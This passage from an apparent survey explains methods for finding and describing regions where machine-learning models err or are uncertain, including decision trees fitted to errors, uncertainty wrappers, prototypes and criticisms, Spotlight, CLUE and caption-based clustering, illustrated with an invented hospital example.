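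Someone must also think of the right feature. The hospital's analysts could add the date of each record and find that the records of untested older patients are mostly old. But if they don't record whether a patient has care at home, no formula can separate out the patients who do.

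## Describing regions with decision trees

Analysts can describe where a model is unreliable by fitting a small decision tree to its errors or uncertainty scores. The tree divides the whole input space into separate regions, whereas a search for rules can return subgroups that overlap or leave some inputs out.

### Choosing what the tree predicts

To fit a tree to errors, analysts need labelled examples and a target that is 1 where the model was wrong and 0 where it was right. The usual algorithm, CART, tries every condition of the form "feature below a cut point" and splits the examples by the one that leaves the two sides purest. It then repeats the process on each side. A common measure of impurity is the Gini index, which for a group with error rate p is

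Gini = 2p(1 − p)

The index is zero if the model is always right or always wrong in the group. The algorithm scores a split by averaging the index over the two sides, weighted by size. The invented hospital offers two possible first splits:

| First split (invented figures) | Patients on each side | Error rate on each side | Average Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 11.8% | 0.208 |
| Under 75 / 75+ | 750 / 250 | 6.4% / 28% | 0.191 |
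| Test done / no test | 800 / 200 | 10% / 19% | 0.206 |

Splitting on age lowers the index most, so the tree does that first. It then splits both age groups by whether patients had the test, which gives four end points, or leaves, with error rates of 5%, 12%, 25% and 40%. Each leaf is a region, and the conditions on the path to it form a conjunction, such as "age 75+ and no test". The best single rule in the search for subgroups merged tested and untested patients aged 75+, but the second level of the tree separates them.

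The target can also be a number, such as the disagreement within an ensemble. CART then chooses the split that leaves the least variance. Suppose that disagreement is 0.3 for the untested younger patients and zero for everyone else. Splitting on the test removes 71% of the variance, while splitting on age removes only 6%. The tree therefore splits on the test first, then separates the untested patients by age. The untested younger patients form the only leaf with high disagreement. The untested patients over 75 have the highest error rate in the hospital, but their leaf has zero disagreement.

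The gap a tree identifies therefore depends on the target it is fitted to. A third possible target is the observed error minus the stated error. A tree fitted to this difference splits on age and then on the test. The leaf with the largest difference contains the untested patients over 75, whose error rate is 34 percentage points higher than the model's probabilities imply.

Uncertainty scores can be computed without knowing patients' outcomes, so the hospital's analysts could also invent any number of patients, including children, and fit a tree to the model's uncertainty scores for them.

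### One leaf for every input

Every input falls in exactly one leaf, so the errors in the leaves add up to the total. In the hospital example, the four leaves contain 30, 18, 50 and 20 errors, for a total of 118. A developer who plans to fix one leaf can see how many errors the others contain. The tree also describes both reliable and unreliable regions, so nobody has to negate a long rule for one to describe the other.

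A drawback of CART is that it is greedy, picking the best split at each step without looking ahead. Suppose a model's error rate is 30% for patients who take exactly one of two drugs and 5% for those who take both or neither, with equal numbers in all four groups. Splitting on either drug leaves an error rate of 17.5% on both sides, so the first split appears useless and CART may stop, although two levels of splits would isolate the high-error groups exactly.

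Finding the best possible tree, like finding the best conjunction, can be very slow in the worst case. Faster computers have nevertheless encouraged work on exact algorithms, and *Surrogate Graph Partitioning for Spatial Prediction* (2025) lists nine papers on them from 2017 to 2023. It argues that exact algorithms make trees more useful as stand-ins for complex models. An exact search would solve the problem with the two drugs, but not the other weaknesses of trees.

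A decision tree can require the same questions in several branches. Suppose the model is unreliable for patients who are "75+ and untested" and for those who are "diabetic and on insulin". Two rules can describe these regions, but a tree that starts with age must repeat the questions about diabetes and insulin for the younger patients and for the tested older ones. This splits the second region across several leaves, each with fewer records.

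Trees are also unstable. If two features are almost equally good for the first split, a slightly different sample can reverse their ranking and change every split below. *Error modeling for surrogates of dynamical systems using machine learning* (2017) notes that single trees often have high variance and overfit. A random forest reduces the variance by averaging many trees, but it has no single set of leaves to read.

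### A separate tree for each topic

Photographs don't come with features like age, so the first systems for images had to obtain some. Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz (2018), in *Towards Accountable AI*, presented Pandora, a set of methods for describing the failures of systems with several components. They tried it on a program that writes captions for images. One component produces words for the objects and activities it detects, a second turns these words into possible captions, and a third picks the best one. Crowd workers judged 57.8% of the captions for 1,000 images good enough for a visually impaired person.

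Pandora groups the images by topic and fits a tree to the verdicts within each group. The trees can use the objects and activities that workers listed, the words that the program detected, or measures of how well each component performed. In the kitchen group, captions often failed if someone was standing. The researchers found that people preferred captions with a more specific activity, such as cooking. In the baseball group, captions were mostly wrong if the program had detected a kite. A user can see whether someone is standing in a photograph, but has to run the detector to find out whether it detects a kite.

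With the workers' lists as features, the separate trees predicted the verdict correctly for 75.6% of images. A single tree for all images was correct for 59.7%, hardly better than always guessing "satisfactory". Part of this advantage comes from the grouping alone, because the share of satisfactory captions ranged from 45.5% to 100% across the ten groups listed in the paper. Guessing the more common verdict in each of these groups would be right 71% of the time on average, compared with 81% for the trees. The 30 groups had only about 33 images each, so the figures for individual groups are rough. *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (2021) notes that Pandora depends on the clustering algorithm to find meaningful groups.

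Nushi and colleagues warn that these trees are not unique. Once a tree has split on one feature, it often omits others that correlate with it, so a reader may wrongly conclude that the omitted features don't matter. They suggest removing a feature and refitting the tree, or ranking all features by how informative each one alone is about failure.

### Trees on features that a network has learned

Collecting labels from crowd workers is slow and expensive. Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, replaced them with features from a second neural network. Their method, Barlow, uses a robust network, which its developers trained to classify images correctly even after small changes designed to mislead it. The features of such networks tend to be easier to recognise than those of ordinary ones. The procedure is as follows:

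1. Take all images with a given true label, such as "purse", or all images that received a given prediction.
2. Compute the robust network's features for each image, and keep the 20 that reveal most about whether the examined model was wrong.
3. Fit a tree with at most three levels to the errors.
4. Report the leaves whose error rate exceeds the average by a chosen margin and that hold at least a chosen share of all errors.
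5. Show a person what each feature in the path responds to, using the images that activate it most, heatmaps, and versions of the images altered to strengthen it.

For purses, the model's error rate was 30.9% overall but 41.8% where feature 1456 was below 0.3641. This leaf of the tree contained 64% of the errors. The condition is unreadable on its own, but the pictures indicated that the feature responds to buckles, so a person could translate it into "purses without a visible buckle". Another tree showed that the model's predictions of "Rhodesian Ridgeback" were wrong more often when the dog had no collar.

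The translation works only if the feature has one recognisable meaning. In one study, 14 machine-learning practitioners at Microsoft each examined trees for two groups of images. All 14 could describe the features in at least one group, but only ten could do so in both. Some features were hard to describe because they stood for two things at once, such as sky and wires.

The purse and dog examples come from the model's training images, because each label had about 1,300 of these and only 50 validation images. The model may have memorised some of its training images, so its errors on new purses could follow a different pattern.

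### Average leaf error rate

Barlow's trees describe errors rather than predict them, so Singla and colleagues needed a score suited to that purpose. Precision is the share of predicted failures that are real, and recall is the share of real failures that the tree predicts. A tree normally predicts failure only in leaves where more than half the examples are errors. If no leaf passes that threshold, the tree never predicts failure and both measures count as zero, even if one leaf has a far higher error rate than the rest.

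The researchers proposed the average leaf error rate (ALER) instead:

ALER = Σ (error rate in the leaf) × (share of all errors that fall in the leaf), summed over the leaves

ALER is the expected error rate of the leaf containing a randomly chosen model error. Because ALER is a weighted average of the leaf error rates, some leaf must have an error rate at least as high.

The paper's worked example has an overall error rate of 0.2 and two leaves, one with an error rate of 0.454. The result is an ALER of 0.291, although one sentence misprints this figure as the overall error rate. The numbers are consistent with 50 errors among 110 images in one leaf and 50 among 390 in the other:

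0.5 × 0.454 + 0.5 × 0.128 = 0.291

Precision and recall are both zero here, while ALER is well above the overall rate of 0.2. The figures for purses are also consistent with the definition, since they imply an error rate of 21.0% in the other leaf and therefore the reported ALER of 0.343.

At the hospital, ALER rises from 0.118 with no splits to 0.192 after the split on age and 0.205 with all four leaves. Splitting a leaf can never lower ALER if analysts measure it on the examples they used to grow the tree. With one image per leaf, it would reach 1. Singla and colleagues found that deeper trees had higher scores, but in the procedure they describe, this would happen even if the extra splits fit only noise. A fair comparison of trees of different depths requires examples that were not used to grow them.

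In most of their tests on an ordinary network, at least 59.6% of the 1,000 labels had a leaf that held more than a fifth of the errors and had an error rate more than ten percentage points above average. The exception was trees with one split on images grouped by prediction, where the share was 21.1%. For a robust network, the share was at least 78.7% in every test.

### Many small trees

FreaAI, a tool from IBM Research (Ackerman, Raz and Zalmanovici, 2021), avoids large trees by fitting a separate one to every set of one, two or three features. With 20 features, this makes 20 + 190 + 1,140 = 1,350 trees. No description involves more than three features, and a poor first split in one tree doesn't affect the others. Regardless of how well each tree predicts, FreaAI searches its splits and keeps the regions with enough errors.

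FreaAI then tests whether the model's accuracy in a region is lower than chance would explain. Suppose a model is right on 230 of 300 test records and on 14 of the 21 in some region. A random draw of 21 records would contain 16.1 correct ones on average. The hypergeometric distribution, which describes such draws, gives a probability of 0.193 for 14 or fewer, so FreaAI would discard the region. At the 5% level, it would keep the region only if 12 or fewer were correct.

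The model was about 85% accurate on census data for 14,653 adults. The tool reported an accuracy of 79.7% for people aged 33 to 64, and 67.3% for 141 people in one class of worker who worked 40 to 43 hours a week.

The regions come from different trees, so they overlap, and FreaAI loses the main advantage of a single tree. In one test on frog calls, it reported 1,640 regions, too many to read in practice, for a model that had made only about 71 errors. The p-values are also too low, because the test uses the same records that the trees had already searched for errors, and the researchers left the correction for multiple tests to later work. They reasonably call the test an initial sanity check.

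### Leaves that extend into empty space

A tree assigns every input to a leaf, including inputs unlike any in the data. In the hospital example, a ten-year-old who has not had the test falls in the leaf "under 75 and no test" and is assigned its error rate of 12%, although that rate was calculated only from adult patients.

The cut points cause a related problem. CART usually places a cut halfway between the nearest records on either side. If a tree separates the clinical model's two groups of patients, aged 5 to 10 and 80 to 90, the cut falls at 45, and a 40-year-old shares a leaf with the children.

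Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2021), in *Density-based interpretable hypercube region partitioning for mixed numeric and categorical data*, noticed that FreaAI's regions sometimes reached into sparse areas in this way. Their remedy fits a tree to the density of the data and cuts out empty space as the tree grows:

1. Give each record a score for how isolated it is, for example the distance to one of its nearest neighbours.
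2. Fit a tree that predicts this score from the features.
3. After each split, look for a gap around the cut point. If it is wider than a set share of the feature's range, make it a separate, empty region.
4. Trim empty margins from the outside of each leaf in the same way.

In one example, a feature runs from 187 to 711 and two leaves meet at 567.5, but no record lies between 469 and 666. The method shortens both leaves and inserts an empty region between them that takes up 38% of the range. The researchers recommend ignoring gaps below 10% of the range, because cutting out every small gap would overfit the partition to the sample. On 1,000 census records with age and weekly hours as features, this threshold gave seven regions with data and three empty ones. One empty region shows that people in their mid-seventies rarely work more than about 55 hours a week.

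The method does not check for gaps in the middle of a leaf. If the clinical model's two age groups were equally dense, the tree might not split between them and could miss the gap from 10 to 80. The method also assumes that each feature's observed minimum and maximum are the limits of what is possible. The youngest patient on record at the hospital is 18, so children would lie outside the partition rather than in an empty region. A single outlier has the opposite effect and makes the limits too wide. One income of $1,000,000 in data that otherwise stop at $200,000 creates an empty region with 80% of the total volume, so it may be wise to drop the most isolated 1% of records first.

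Empty regions have no error rate. The researchers suggest only that errors may be common if new data later fall there.

### An upper bound for each leaf

Engineers of safety-critical systems often need a guaranteed limit on the error rate more than an estimate. *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (2019) introduced uncertainty wrappers, which attach such a limit to every leaf of a decision tree. A wrapper treats the model as a black box. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) explains that the wrapper fits a tree to whether the model was right, using factors that people understand, such as rain, a dirty lens or the distance to a pedestrian. The wrapper then uses separate calibration data to compute an upper bound on the error rate in each leaf, at a confidence level that the user chooses.

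The bound depends heavily on the number of calibration examples. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023) required at least 200 per leaf and a confidence level of 99.9%. If the model made no errors on 200 examples, the exact binomial bound u would satisfy

(1 − u)²⁰⁰ = 0.001, so u ≈ 3.4%

*Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023), a study of cell classification, used a confidence level of 99% and required only 50 examples in some leaves. At that confidence level, a leaf with no errors in 50 examples has an upper bound of 8.8% on its error rate.

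Large leaves can hide the worst region. If the hospital's analysts calibrated the tree on 1,000 patients like those in the example and required at least 200 per leaf, they would have to remove both leaves for untested patients. Only the split on age would remain, and the 50 untested patients over 75 would be grouped into a leaf with an error rate of 28%.

Calibrating on data that was not used to build the tree removes the bias from searching for regions. FreaAI's test does not remove this bias. But the stated confidence applies to each leaf's bound separately. With 20 leaves, the chance that at least one bound is too low can reach about 18% if each bound has 99% confidence, or about 2% if each has 99.9%.

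The calibration data must also represent the conditions in which people will use the model. A wrapper therefore includes a separate check that each input is within the intended scope. For a car, this might compare its GPS position with the area the developers built the system for. The hospital could declare the model out of scope for anyone under 18, which would exclude the ten-year-old, but only because someone had thought of children in advance.

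### Jumps at the boundaries

A tree's estimate changes abruptly at each cut point. Gerber and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian whose distance from the camera changes from 14.9 to 15.1 metres. If the tree has a cut at 15 metres, the estimated uncertainty may jump even though the image is almost the same. The leaf averages may still be correct, but a user could reasonably distrust them near the cut.

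The researchers compared ordinary trees with five smoother alternatives, including random forests and fuzzy trees. A fuzzy tree can send an input down two branches at once, for example with a weight of 0.5 each, and average the leaves the input reaches. In the worst case, a fuzzy tree with h levels uses 2ʰ leaves for one input, so a reader might have to examine 32 leaves with five levels and 256 with eight.

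In tests with a pedestrian detector on simulated street scenes, all five alternatives smoothed the estimates but were slower and harder to interpret. Random forests did best on the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and what happened, though some components of the score got worse. Smoothing also means that each input no longer belongs to a single region, and a bound calibrated for one leaf does not automatically apply to an average of several leaves.

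Another option is to keep the tree and warn users near its boundaries. Peddi and Bezzo (2023), in *A Decision Tree-based Monitoring and Recovery Framework for Autonomous Robots*, do something similar with a tree that diagnoses robot faults. They collect the training examples within a certain distance of the new input and treat every fault among them as possible. A hospital could likewise list the error rates of all leaves that contain similar patients, so a doctor treating a 74-year-old without the test would see both 12% and 40%.

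## Describing regions with prototypes, clusters and counterfactual examples

People can often recognise a kind of image more easily than they can define it, so analysts sometimes describe a region by showing example inputs from it instead of stating conditions. But each example is a single point, so the reader also needs a rule for which other inputs it represents.

### How an example stands for a region

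Let p be a prototype, an example chosen to stand for similar inputs, and let d measure distance. One option is a ball around p with radius r:

{x : d(x, p) ≤ r}

Another is the nearest-neighbour cell of p, which contains every input that is at least as close to p as to any other prototype q:

{x : d(x, p) ≤ d(x, q) for every other q}

A prototype can also stand for a cluster, a set of records that an algorithm has grouped because they are similar.

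A ball excludes distant inputs, whereas cells, like the leaves of a tree, fill the whole input space, including parts without data. Adding a prototype shrinks the cells around it, even though the other prototypes stay the same. A cluster contains only existing records, so assigning new inputs to it requires a ball, a cell or some other rule.

Prototypes, clusters and counterfactual examples all depend on the distance measure. Suppose the prototype is a patient aged 80 with a systolic blood pressure of 120, and the region is a ball of radius 1 around that patient. In the first three rows of the table, a difference of 10 years or 10 units of pressure counts as a distance of 1.

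| Distance measure | Age 86, pressure 126 | Age 88, pressure 128 | Age 80, pressure 135 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the two differences | 1.20, outside | 1.60, outside | 1.50, outside |
| Straight line | 0.85, inside | 1.13, outside | 1.50, outside |
| Larger of the two differences | 0.60, inside | 0.80, inside | 1.50, outside |
| Straight line, 20 units of pressure count as 1 | 0.67, inside | 0.89, inside | 0.75, inside |

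On a graph of age against pressure, the regions are a diamond, a circle, a square and an ellipse. Changing the scale can also move a patient to a different cell. If a second prototype is aged 60 with a pressure of 140, a patient aged 68 with a pressure of 124 is closer to the 80-year-old prototype on the scale used for the circle, but closer to the 60-year-old on the scale used for the ellipse.

A reader who sees only the prototype can't tell which of these regions the analyst means. When the data has only two features, the analyst can specify the region by stating the distance measure and the radius. For photographs, analysts usually measure distance using features that a network has learned. Readers can't see those features, so they judge similarity by eye and may imagine a different region.

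### Prototypes and criticisms

Typical examples can also make a dataset look more uniform than it is. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!*, therefore show prototypes together with criticisms, which are examples that the prototypes represent badly. Their method, MMD-critic, uses a kernel k(x, x′) that measures how similar two inputs are. Jitkrittum (2017), in a talk also titled *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*, writes the score for a set S of m prototypes, chosen from n records, as

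J(S) = (2/nm) × Σ k(record, prototype) − (1/m²) × Σ k(prototype, prototype)

The sums run over all pairs. The first term raises J when the prototypes resemble many records, and the second lowers it when they resemble one another. Maximising J minimises the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the records and the prototypes, a measure of how much their distributions differ.

MMD-critic adds prototypes one at a time, choosing whichever raises J most. Under certain conditions on the kernel, the chosen set scores at least 63% of the best possible J. One set of sufficient conditions requires the similarity between any two different records to be at most 1/(n³ + 2n² − 2n − 3) of a record's similarity to itself, where n is the number of records. For 1,000 records, that is about one billionth, which would make the kernel nearly useless for measuring resemblance. The greedy search may still work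 well with ordinary kernels, but these conditions don't guarantee it.

To choose criticisms, the method computes a witness function:

f(x) = average similarity of x to the records − average similarity of x to the prototypes

Criticisms are records where f is far from zero, in either direction. A further term in the objective favours criticisms that differ from one another.

In the invented hospital, suppose two patients have a similarity of 1 if they belong to the same group and 0 otherwise. A patient's witness function value is then their group's share of the patients minus its share of the prototypes. The best two prototypes are one tested patient under 75 and one tested patient over 75. The first criticism is another tested patient over 75, because this group makes up a fifth of the patients but half of the prototypes. The second is an untested patient under 75. The witness function is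 closest to zero for untested patients over 75, the group with the highest error rate.

Criticisms show where the chosen prototypes misrepresent the data. Because the method never uses the model, they don't show where the model makes errors. They may also miss a very small group, because such a group hardly changes the average similarity to the records.

The witness function can nevertheless compare other pairs of distributions. Lloyd and Ghahramani (2015), in *Statistical Model Criticism using Kernel Two Sample Tests*, used it to find where a statistical model most misrepresents its data. The hospital's analysts could compare current patients with the training records, or the model's errors with all patients:

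| Group (invented figures) | Patients minus prototypes | Patients minus training records | Errors minus patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–74, test done | +0.10 | −0.03 | −0.35 |
| Ages 75+, test done | −0.30 | −0.01 | +0.22 |
| Ages 18–74, no test | +0.15 | +0.15 | 0.00 |
| Ages 75+, no test | +0.05 | −0.11 | +0.12 |

The comparison with the training records identifies the untested younger patients, for whom the hospital has too few records. The comparison with the errors identifies both groups over 75. With this kernel, the values from the error comparison equal the excess-error score from subgroup discovery divided by the overall error rate. A smoother kernel would give the same kind of score to neighbourhoods that no short rule describes.

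Kim and colleagues suggested, as future work, evaluating machine-learning models with kernels that depend on the model. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, objected that they had compared MMD-critic only with ways of choosing prototypes and not with ways of finding outliers. The experiments therefore leave open whether criticisms reveal unusual inputs any better than a simple outlier score does.

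### Spotlight

Spotlight, which d'Eon and colleagues presented in *The Spotlight* (2022), searches directly for places where the model's losses are high. It represents each labelled example i by features hᵢ from a late layer of the network. It then moves a centre μ and adjusts a radius r to maximise

Σ wᵢℓᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = max(0, 1 − ‖hᵢ − μ‖²/r²)

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i. The example's weight wᵢ is 1 at the centre of the ball and falls to 0 at the edge. The analyst sets a minimum for the total weight, because otherwise the ball could shrink to the single worst example. To find another area, the method reduces the losses of the examples it has already found and searches again.

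What Spotlight finds depends on the loss used, which is often −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the true outcome. If every patient in a hospital group has the group's average stated error, the average loss is 1.16 for untested patients over 75 and 0.56 for tested ones. The untested group's error rate is 1.6 times as high (40% against 25%), but its average loss is about twice as high because −ln p is large when the model is confident and wrong.

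Spotlight needs no named features, but its result is a ball in a space that may have hundreds of dimensions. An analyst has to look at the examples with the largest weights and guess what they share. A ball in so many dimensions can also fit errors that occurred by chance, so analysts should check the loss inside the ball on examples that were not used in the search.

### Partitioning the data before looking for errors

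Spotlight requires labels for all the examples it searches. In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) look for confident errors when labels are expensive. They assume that an oracle, such as a person, can give the true label of an input. They also assume that confident errors are concentrated in certain parts of the input space, and that the available features can distinguish those parts.

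The search covers inputs to which the model gives one chosen label, such as "cat", with confidence above a threshold. In descriptive space partitioning, the first stage, the method groups these inputs and attaches a rule to each group:

1. List candidate conjunctions of conditions that many inputs satisfy.
2. Give each conjunction a cost. The cost rises with the differences in features and confidence among the inputs it covers and with the number of its conditions. It falls with the distance from those inputs to the centres of the other candidates.
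3. Choose the conjunction that covers the most new inputs per unit of cost, and repeat until every input is covered.
4. If several chosen conjunctions cover an input, assign it to the one whose centre is closest.

Lakkaraju and colleagues state that the total cost is at most about ln N times the minimum for N inputs. This standard result for covering problems requires positive costs, but subtracting the distances to other centres can make a cost negative. The last step also makes the descriptions match their groups less accurately, because an input can satisfy one group's rule but belong to another group.

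In the second stage, the method decides which inputs to send to the oracle. It treats the groups like slot machines with unknown payouts, an approach known as a multi-armed bandit. After querying one random input from each group, it repeatedly chooses the group with the highest sum of two numbers: the average payoff so far, and a bonus that is larger for groups with few queries. The payoff is

(1 if the model was wrong, 0 if it was right) − 0.2 × cost of the label

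Each query removes an input from its group, so the method gives less weight to older results as the group shrinks.

The researchers tested the method on four datasets:

- 10,000 sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative, with some kinds of negative sentence removed from the training data
- 10,000 sentences labelled subjective or objective, with a similar bias
- 50,000 Amazon reviews, with a model trained on electronics and tested on books
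- 25,000 photographs of cats and dogs, with only black dogs and no black cats in the training data

To check the partition, they computed the entropy of the confident errors across the groups, which is lower if a few groups contain most of the errors. Their partitions had lower entropy than those produced by three versions of k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. This comparison is hard to interpret without knowing the number of groups, since a partition with only one group would have zero entropy. A fairer test kept the number and sizes of the groups but shuffled the inputs among them. The real partitions had about 32–37% lower entropy than the shuffled ones, so the errors were concentrated in certain groups.

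The oracle could label a fifth of the inputs in the search. On the photographs, the full method lost the least payoff relative to an ideal search, doing better than random sampling and than choosing either the least confident predictions or the inputs furthest from the training data. One group contained white chihuahuas, another white cats and a third brown dogs. The method sent many of the dogs to the oracle but few of the cats, because the training data included white cats.

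In these experiments the confidence threshold was only 0.65. A perfectly calibrated model would be wrong on 35% of its predictions at that level, so some of the errors found were probably to be expected. The descriptions of the photographs consisted of superpixels (small patches of an image), so a person still had to look at the patches and recognise chihuahuas.

The search gives the same reward for finding the twentieth error in a group as for the first, although the twentieth tells a developer little more about where the model fails. Dong, Zhang and Demartini describe this weakness in *A Region Selection Model to Identify Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets* and credit Bansal and Weld with an alternative that rewards finding errors that cover new parts of the data. Their own method clusters images by the features of a pretrained network, with one cluster per label. It sends an image to the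 oracle if its cluster's label differs from the model's prediction, then retrains the network on the answers and repeats. This narrows the search but produces a list of suspect images without a description.

### CLUE

Prototypes and clusters show what an unreliable region contains, while a counterfactual example shows how an input could change to fall outside it. CLUE, the method by Antorán and colleagues introduced earlier, starts from an uncertain input x₀ and looks for a similar, realistic input on which the model is certain.

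Searching among raw inputs works badly. For a handwritten digit, the quickest way to lower the uncertainty may be to add faint noise that means nothing to a person. CLUE therefore uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks trained to reproduce typical data. Its encoder compresses an input into a few numbers z, called latent variables, and its decoder g turns z back into an input. In the experiments, an image of 784 pixels became 20 latent variables. CLUE minimises

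L(z) = u(g(z)) + λₓ × ‖g(z) − x₀‖₁ + λᵧ × (difference between the predictions for g(z) and x₀)

The first term is the model's uncertainty. The second adds up the absolute changes in the features, which favours changing only a few. The third discourages changes in the prediction, but the researchers set its weight, λᵧ, to zero in their main experiments. The search begins at the encoding of x₀ and adjusts z in at most 35 small steps. The explanation shown is the difference between g(z) and x₀.

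An input can have several such explanations. One person in a dataset on reoffending was a woman over 45, charged with a felony, with one earlier conviction. The model's prediction became certain if CLUE reduced the charge to a misdemeanour and removed the conviction, or if it changed her sex to male and her age to between 25 and 45. Another run changed her race and age without reducing the uncertainty enough.

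Antorán and colleagues compared CLUE with two alternatives on artificial data with known uncertainty, which they generated by training another generative model. In one comparison, explanations scored well if they removed uncertainty and stayed realistic. The listed scores show CLUE winning six of ten tests and sharing a three-way tie in another, although the paper claims it did best in eight. CLUE had a clear advantage on images of digits, but one of the alternatives did better on the dataset with only four features.

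### What people learned from CLUE

In the main user study, participants saw one input on which the model was uncertain and one on which it was certain. They then predicted whether the model would be certain about a new input. The study had four versions, which differed only in how the researchers chose the certain example. Ten graduate students in machine learning took each version and answered 18 questions about law students and criminal defendants.

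| Source of the certain example | Correct, all questions | Correct, model certain | Correct, model uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLUE | 82% | 71% | 96% |
| Chosen by another person | 62% | 38% | 93% |
| Chosen at random | 62% | 31% | 100% |
| One step in the direction that lowers uncertainty fastest | 53% | 21% | 93% |

These figures imply that the model was certain about ten of the 18 new inputs. Answering "certain" every time would have been right 56% of the time, more often than the group in the last row. Participants without CLUE mostly answered "uncertain", and CLUE's advantage came almost entirely from helping people recognise the inputs on which the model was certain.

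The study's results don't show whether people could recognise uncertain inputs that weren't close to the examples, because a participant in a pilot study had matched each new input with a similar uncertain one.

In a smaller study, Antorán and colleagues deliberately created gaps in a model's training data. From a set of images of fours, sevens and nines, they deleted 520 sevens (40 with a dash through the stem and the 12 nearest neighbours of each). They did the same for fours with closed tops. The model became uncertain about both kinds of digit. Five students who saw labelled examples judged the model's certainty correctly for 67% of new digits, and five others who also saw CLUE's changes did so for 88%. This suggests that people can generalise from several examples when the relevant feature is visible. But the students only had to predict the model's certainty for single digits, not name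 the gap as "sevens with a dash".

### Whether many changes add up to a region

If the same change would make the model certain about many uncertain inputs, that change suggests what the inputs have in common. In the hospital example, the model would become certain about most untested younger patients if they had the test. Grouping inputs by the change they need could therefore reveal the condition "no test". It would not reveal the age limit, because the search excludes untested patients over 75, about whom the model is already certain.

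Some changes could lead users to a region where the model is wrong more often. Suppose ages have a standard deviation of 10 years. Changing a tested 96-year-old's age to 74 is then a change of 2.2 standard deviations. CLUE counts a change in a yes-or-no feature as two standard deviations, so removing the test is the smaller change. The model would be more certain without the test, but its error rate for such untested patients is 40% instead of 25%.

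CLUE's autoencoder learns what is realistic from its training data. If those data have the same gap as the model's, the autoencoder may be unable to produce inputs inside the gap. For the clinical model trained on patients aged 5 to 10 and 80 to 90, the decoder might reconstruct a 40-year-old as a child before the search even begins. The explanation would then show the nearest edge of the data. Antorán and colleagues saw a related effect with autoencoders that were too simple, which removed much of the uncertainty by failing to reproduce unusual features. They suggest training the autoencoder on additional unlabelled data, which would help if those data included people aged 40.

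An older method, uncertainty sensitivity analysis, loses still more information by averaging. It measures how quickly uncertainty changes with each feature at every test input, then averages the results into one importance score per feature. These scores don't show where a region's boundaries are. For the digits, a map of the scores looked like random noise.

### Making examples less vague

Showing boundary cases is one way to answer the criticism that prototypes are vague. For the clinical model, a single example of a 45-year-old could represent any age range that includes 45. Adding a 10-year-old and an 80-year-old as the nearest reliable cases shows that the unreliable range lies between those ages, provided that the reader knows it has no gaps.

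Pairs of similar inputs can do the same for a conjunction. In the hospital, an untested patient of 76 differs from an untested patient of 74 only in age, and from a tested patient of 76 only in having had no test. These two pairs show that both conditions matter. A conjunction with m conditions needs m such pairs, each changing one feature just enough to cross its limit. CLUE's pairs are less informative here because they often change several features at once, so a reader can't tell whether every change was necessary.

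Another option is to show more varied examples, as MMD-critic does. In a pilot study, Kim and colleagues asked people to assign photographs of animals to the right group, such as red fox or kit fox. Accuracy was 87.5% when participants saw prototypes and criticisms, 75% with prototypes alone, 55% with randomly chosen images and 56% with all the images. Participants were also slower with criticisms, taking 1.37 minutes per question compared with 1.04 with prototypes alone. As Jitkrittum points out, only three or four people took part, which is far too few to establish a difference of 12.5 percentage points. People can also already tell kinds of animal apart by eye, whereas a model's unreliable region may not look like any familiar kind.

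Analysts can also attach words to the examples. Lakkaraju and colleagues do this with rules, and later methods write captions for clusters.

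## Describing regions in natural language

Regions of image or text data need descriptions in words. Rules over pixels are unreadable, and rules over tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model receives, break easily. A person can check the rule "token 7 is 'not' and token 8 is 'good'", but it fails if a review has one more word at the beginning. The description "reviews that negate a positive word" covers the review with or without the extra word.

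### Deciding whether an input fits a sentence

A formula comes with its own test, since anyone can compare a patient's age with 75. A sentence names a region only together with a procedure that decides whether an input fits it. The procedure may be a person, a language model, or a vision-language model, which takes both images and text. Call it a judge J, and let c be a sentence. The region is then

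{x : J(c, x) = 1}

Two judges can pick out different regions from the same description. Suppose that 80 of 1,000 photographs have a blurred main subject and another 120 have a sharp subject in front of a blurred background. A model mislabels 32 of the 80, 12 of the 120 and 56 of the remaining 800. When two judges pick out the "blurry photos", one accepts any photo with blur in it, while the other accepts only those with a blurred subject.

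| Judge (invented figures) | Photos accepted | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts any blur | 200 | 44 | 22% |
| Accepts a blurred subject | 80 | 32 | 40% |

Both readings of "blurry photos" are reasonable, but with a limit of 30%, the phrase describes a knowledge gap only under the second judge's reading. The judges agree on 88% of all the photos, mostly because 800 have no blur. They agree on only 80 of the 200 photos that at least one of them accepts. Changing the description to "photos whose main subject is out of focus" would remove most of the disagreement, though borderline cases would remain.

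A judge can also return a grade. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, ask a vision-language model whether part of an image fits a sentence. They then compare the raw scores z that the model gives to the answers "yes" and "no":

grade = e^z(yes) / (e^z(yes) + e^z(no))

If z is 2 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the grade is 0.88. The grade measures how strongly the model's output favours "yes" over "no". It equals the chance that the sentence is true of the image only if the model is well calibrated on such questions.

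### Clustering first, then captioning

One way to find a region and its sentence is to cluster the data and caption the clusters afterwards. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, did this with cross-modal embeddings, which represent images and text as points in the same space. A network learns this space from images paired with captions, so a photograph of a dog should lie close to the words "a photo of a dog". Domino has three steps:

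1. Place every labelled example in the shared space.
2. Fit a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the data as overlapping clouds, each with its own centre and spread. Domino's version also uses the true labels and the examined model's predictions, so it groups examples that look alike and on which the model makes similar mistakes.
3. Describe each group with text that lies close to it in the shared space.

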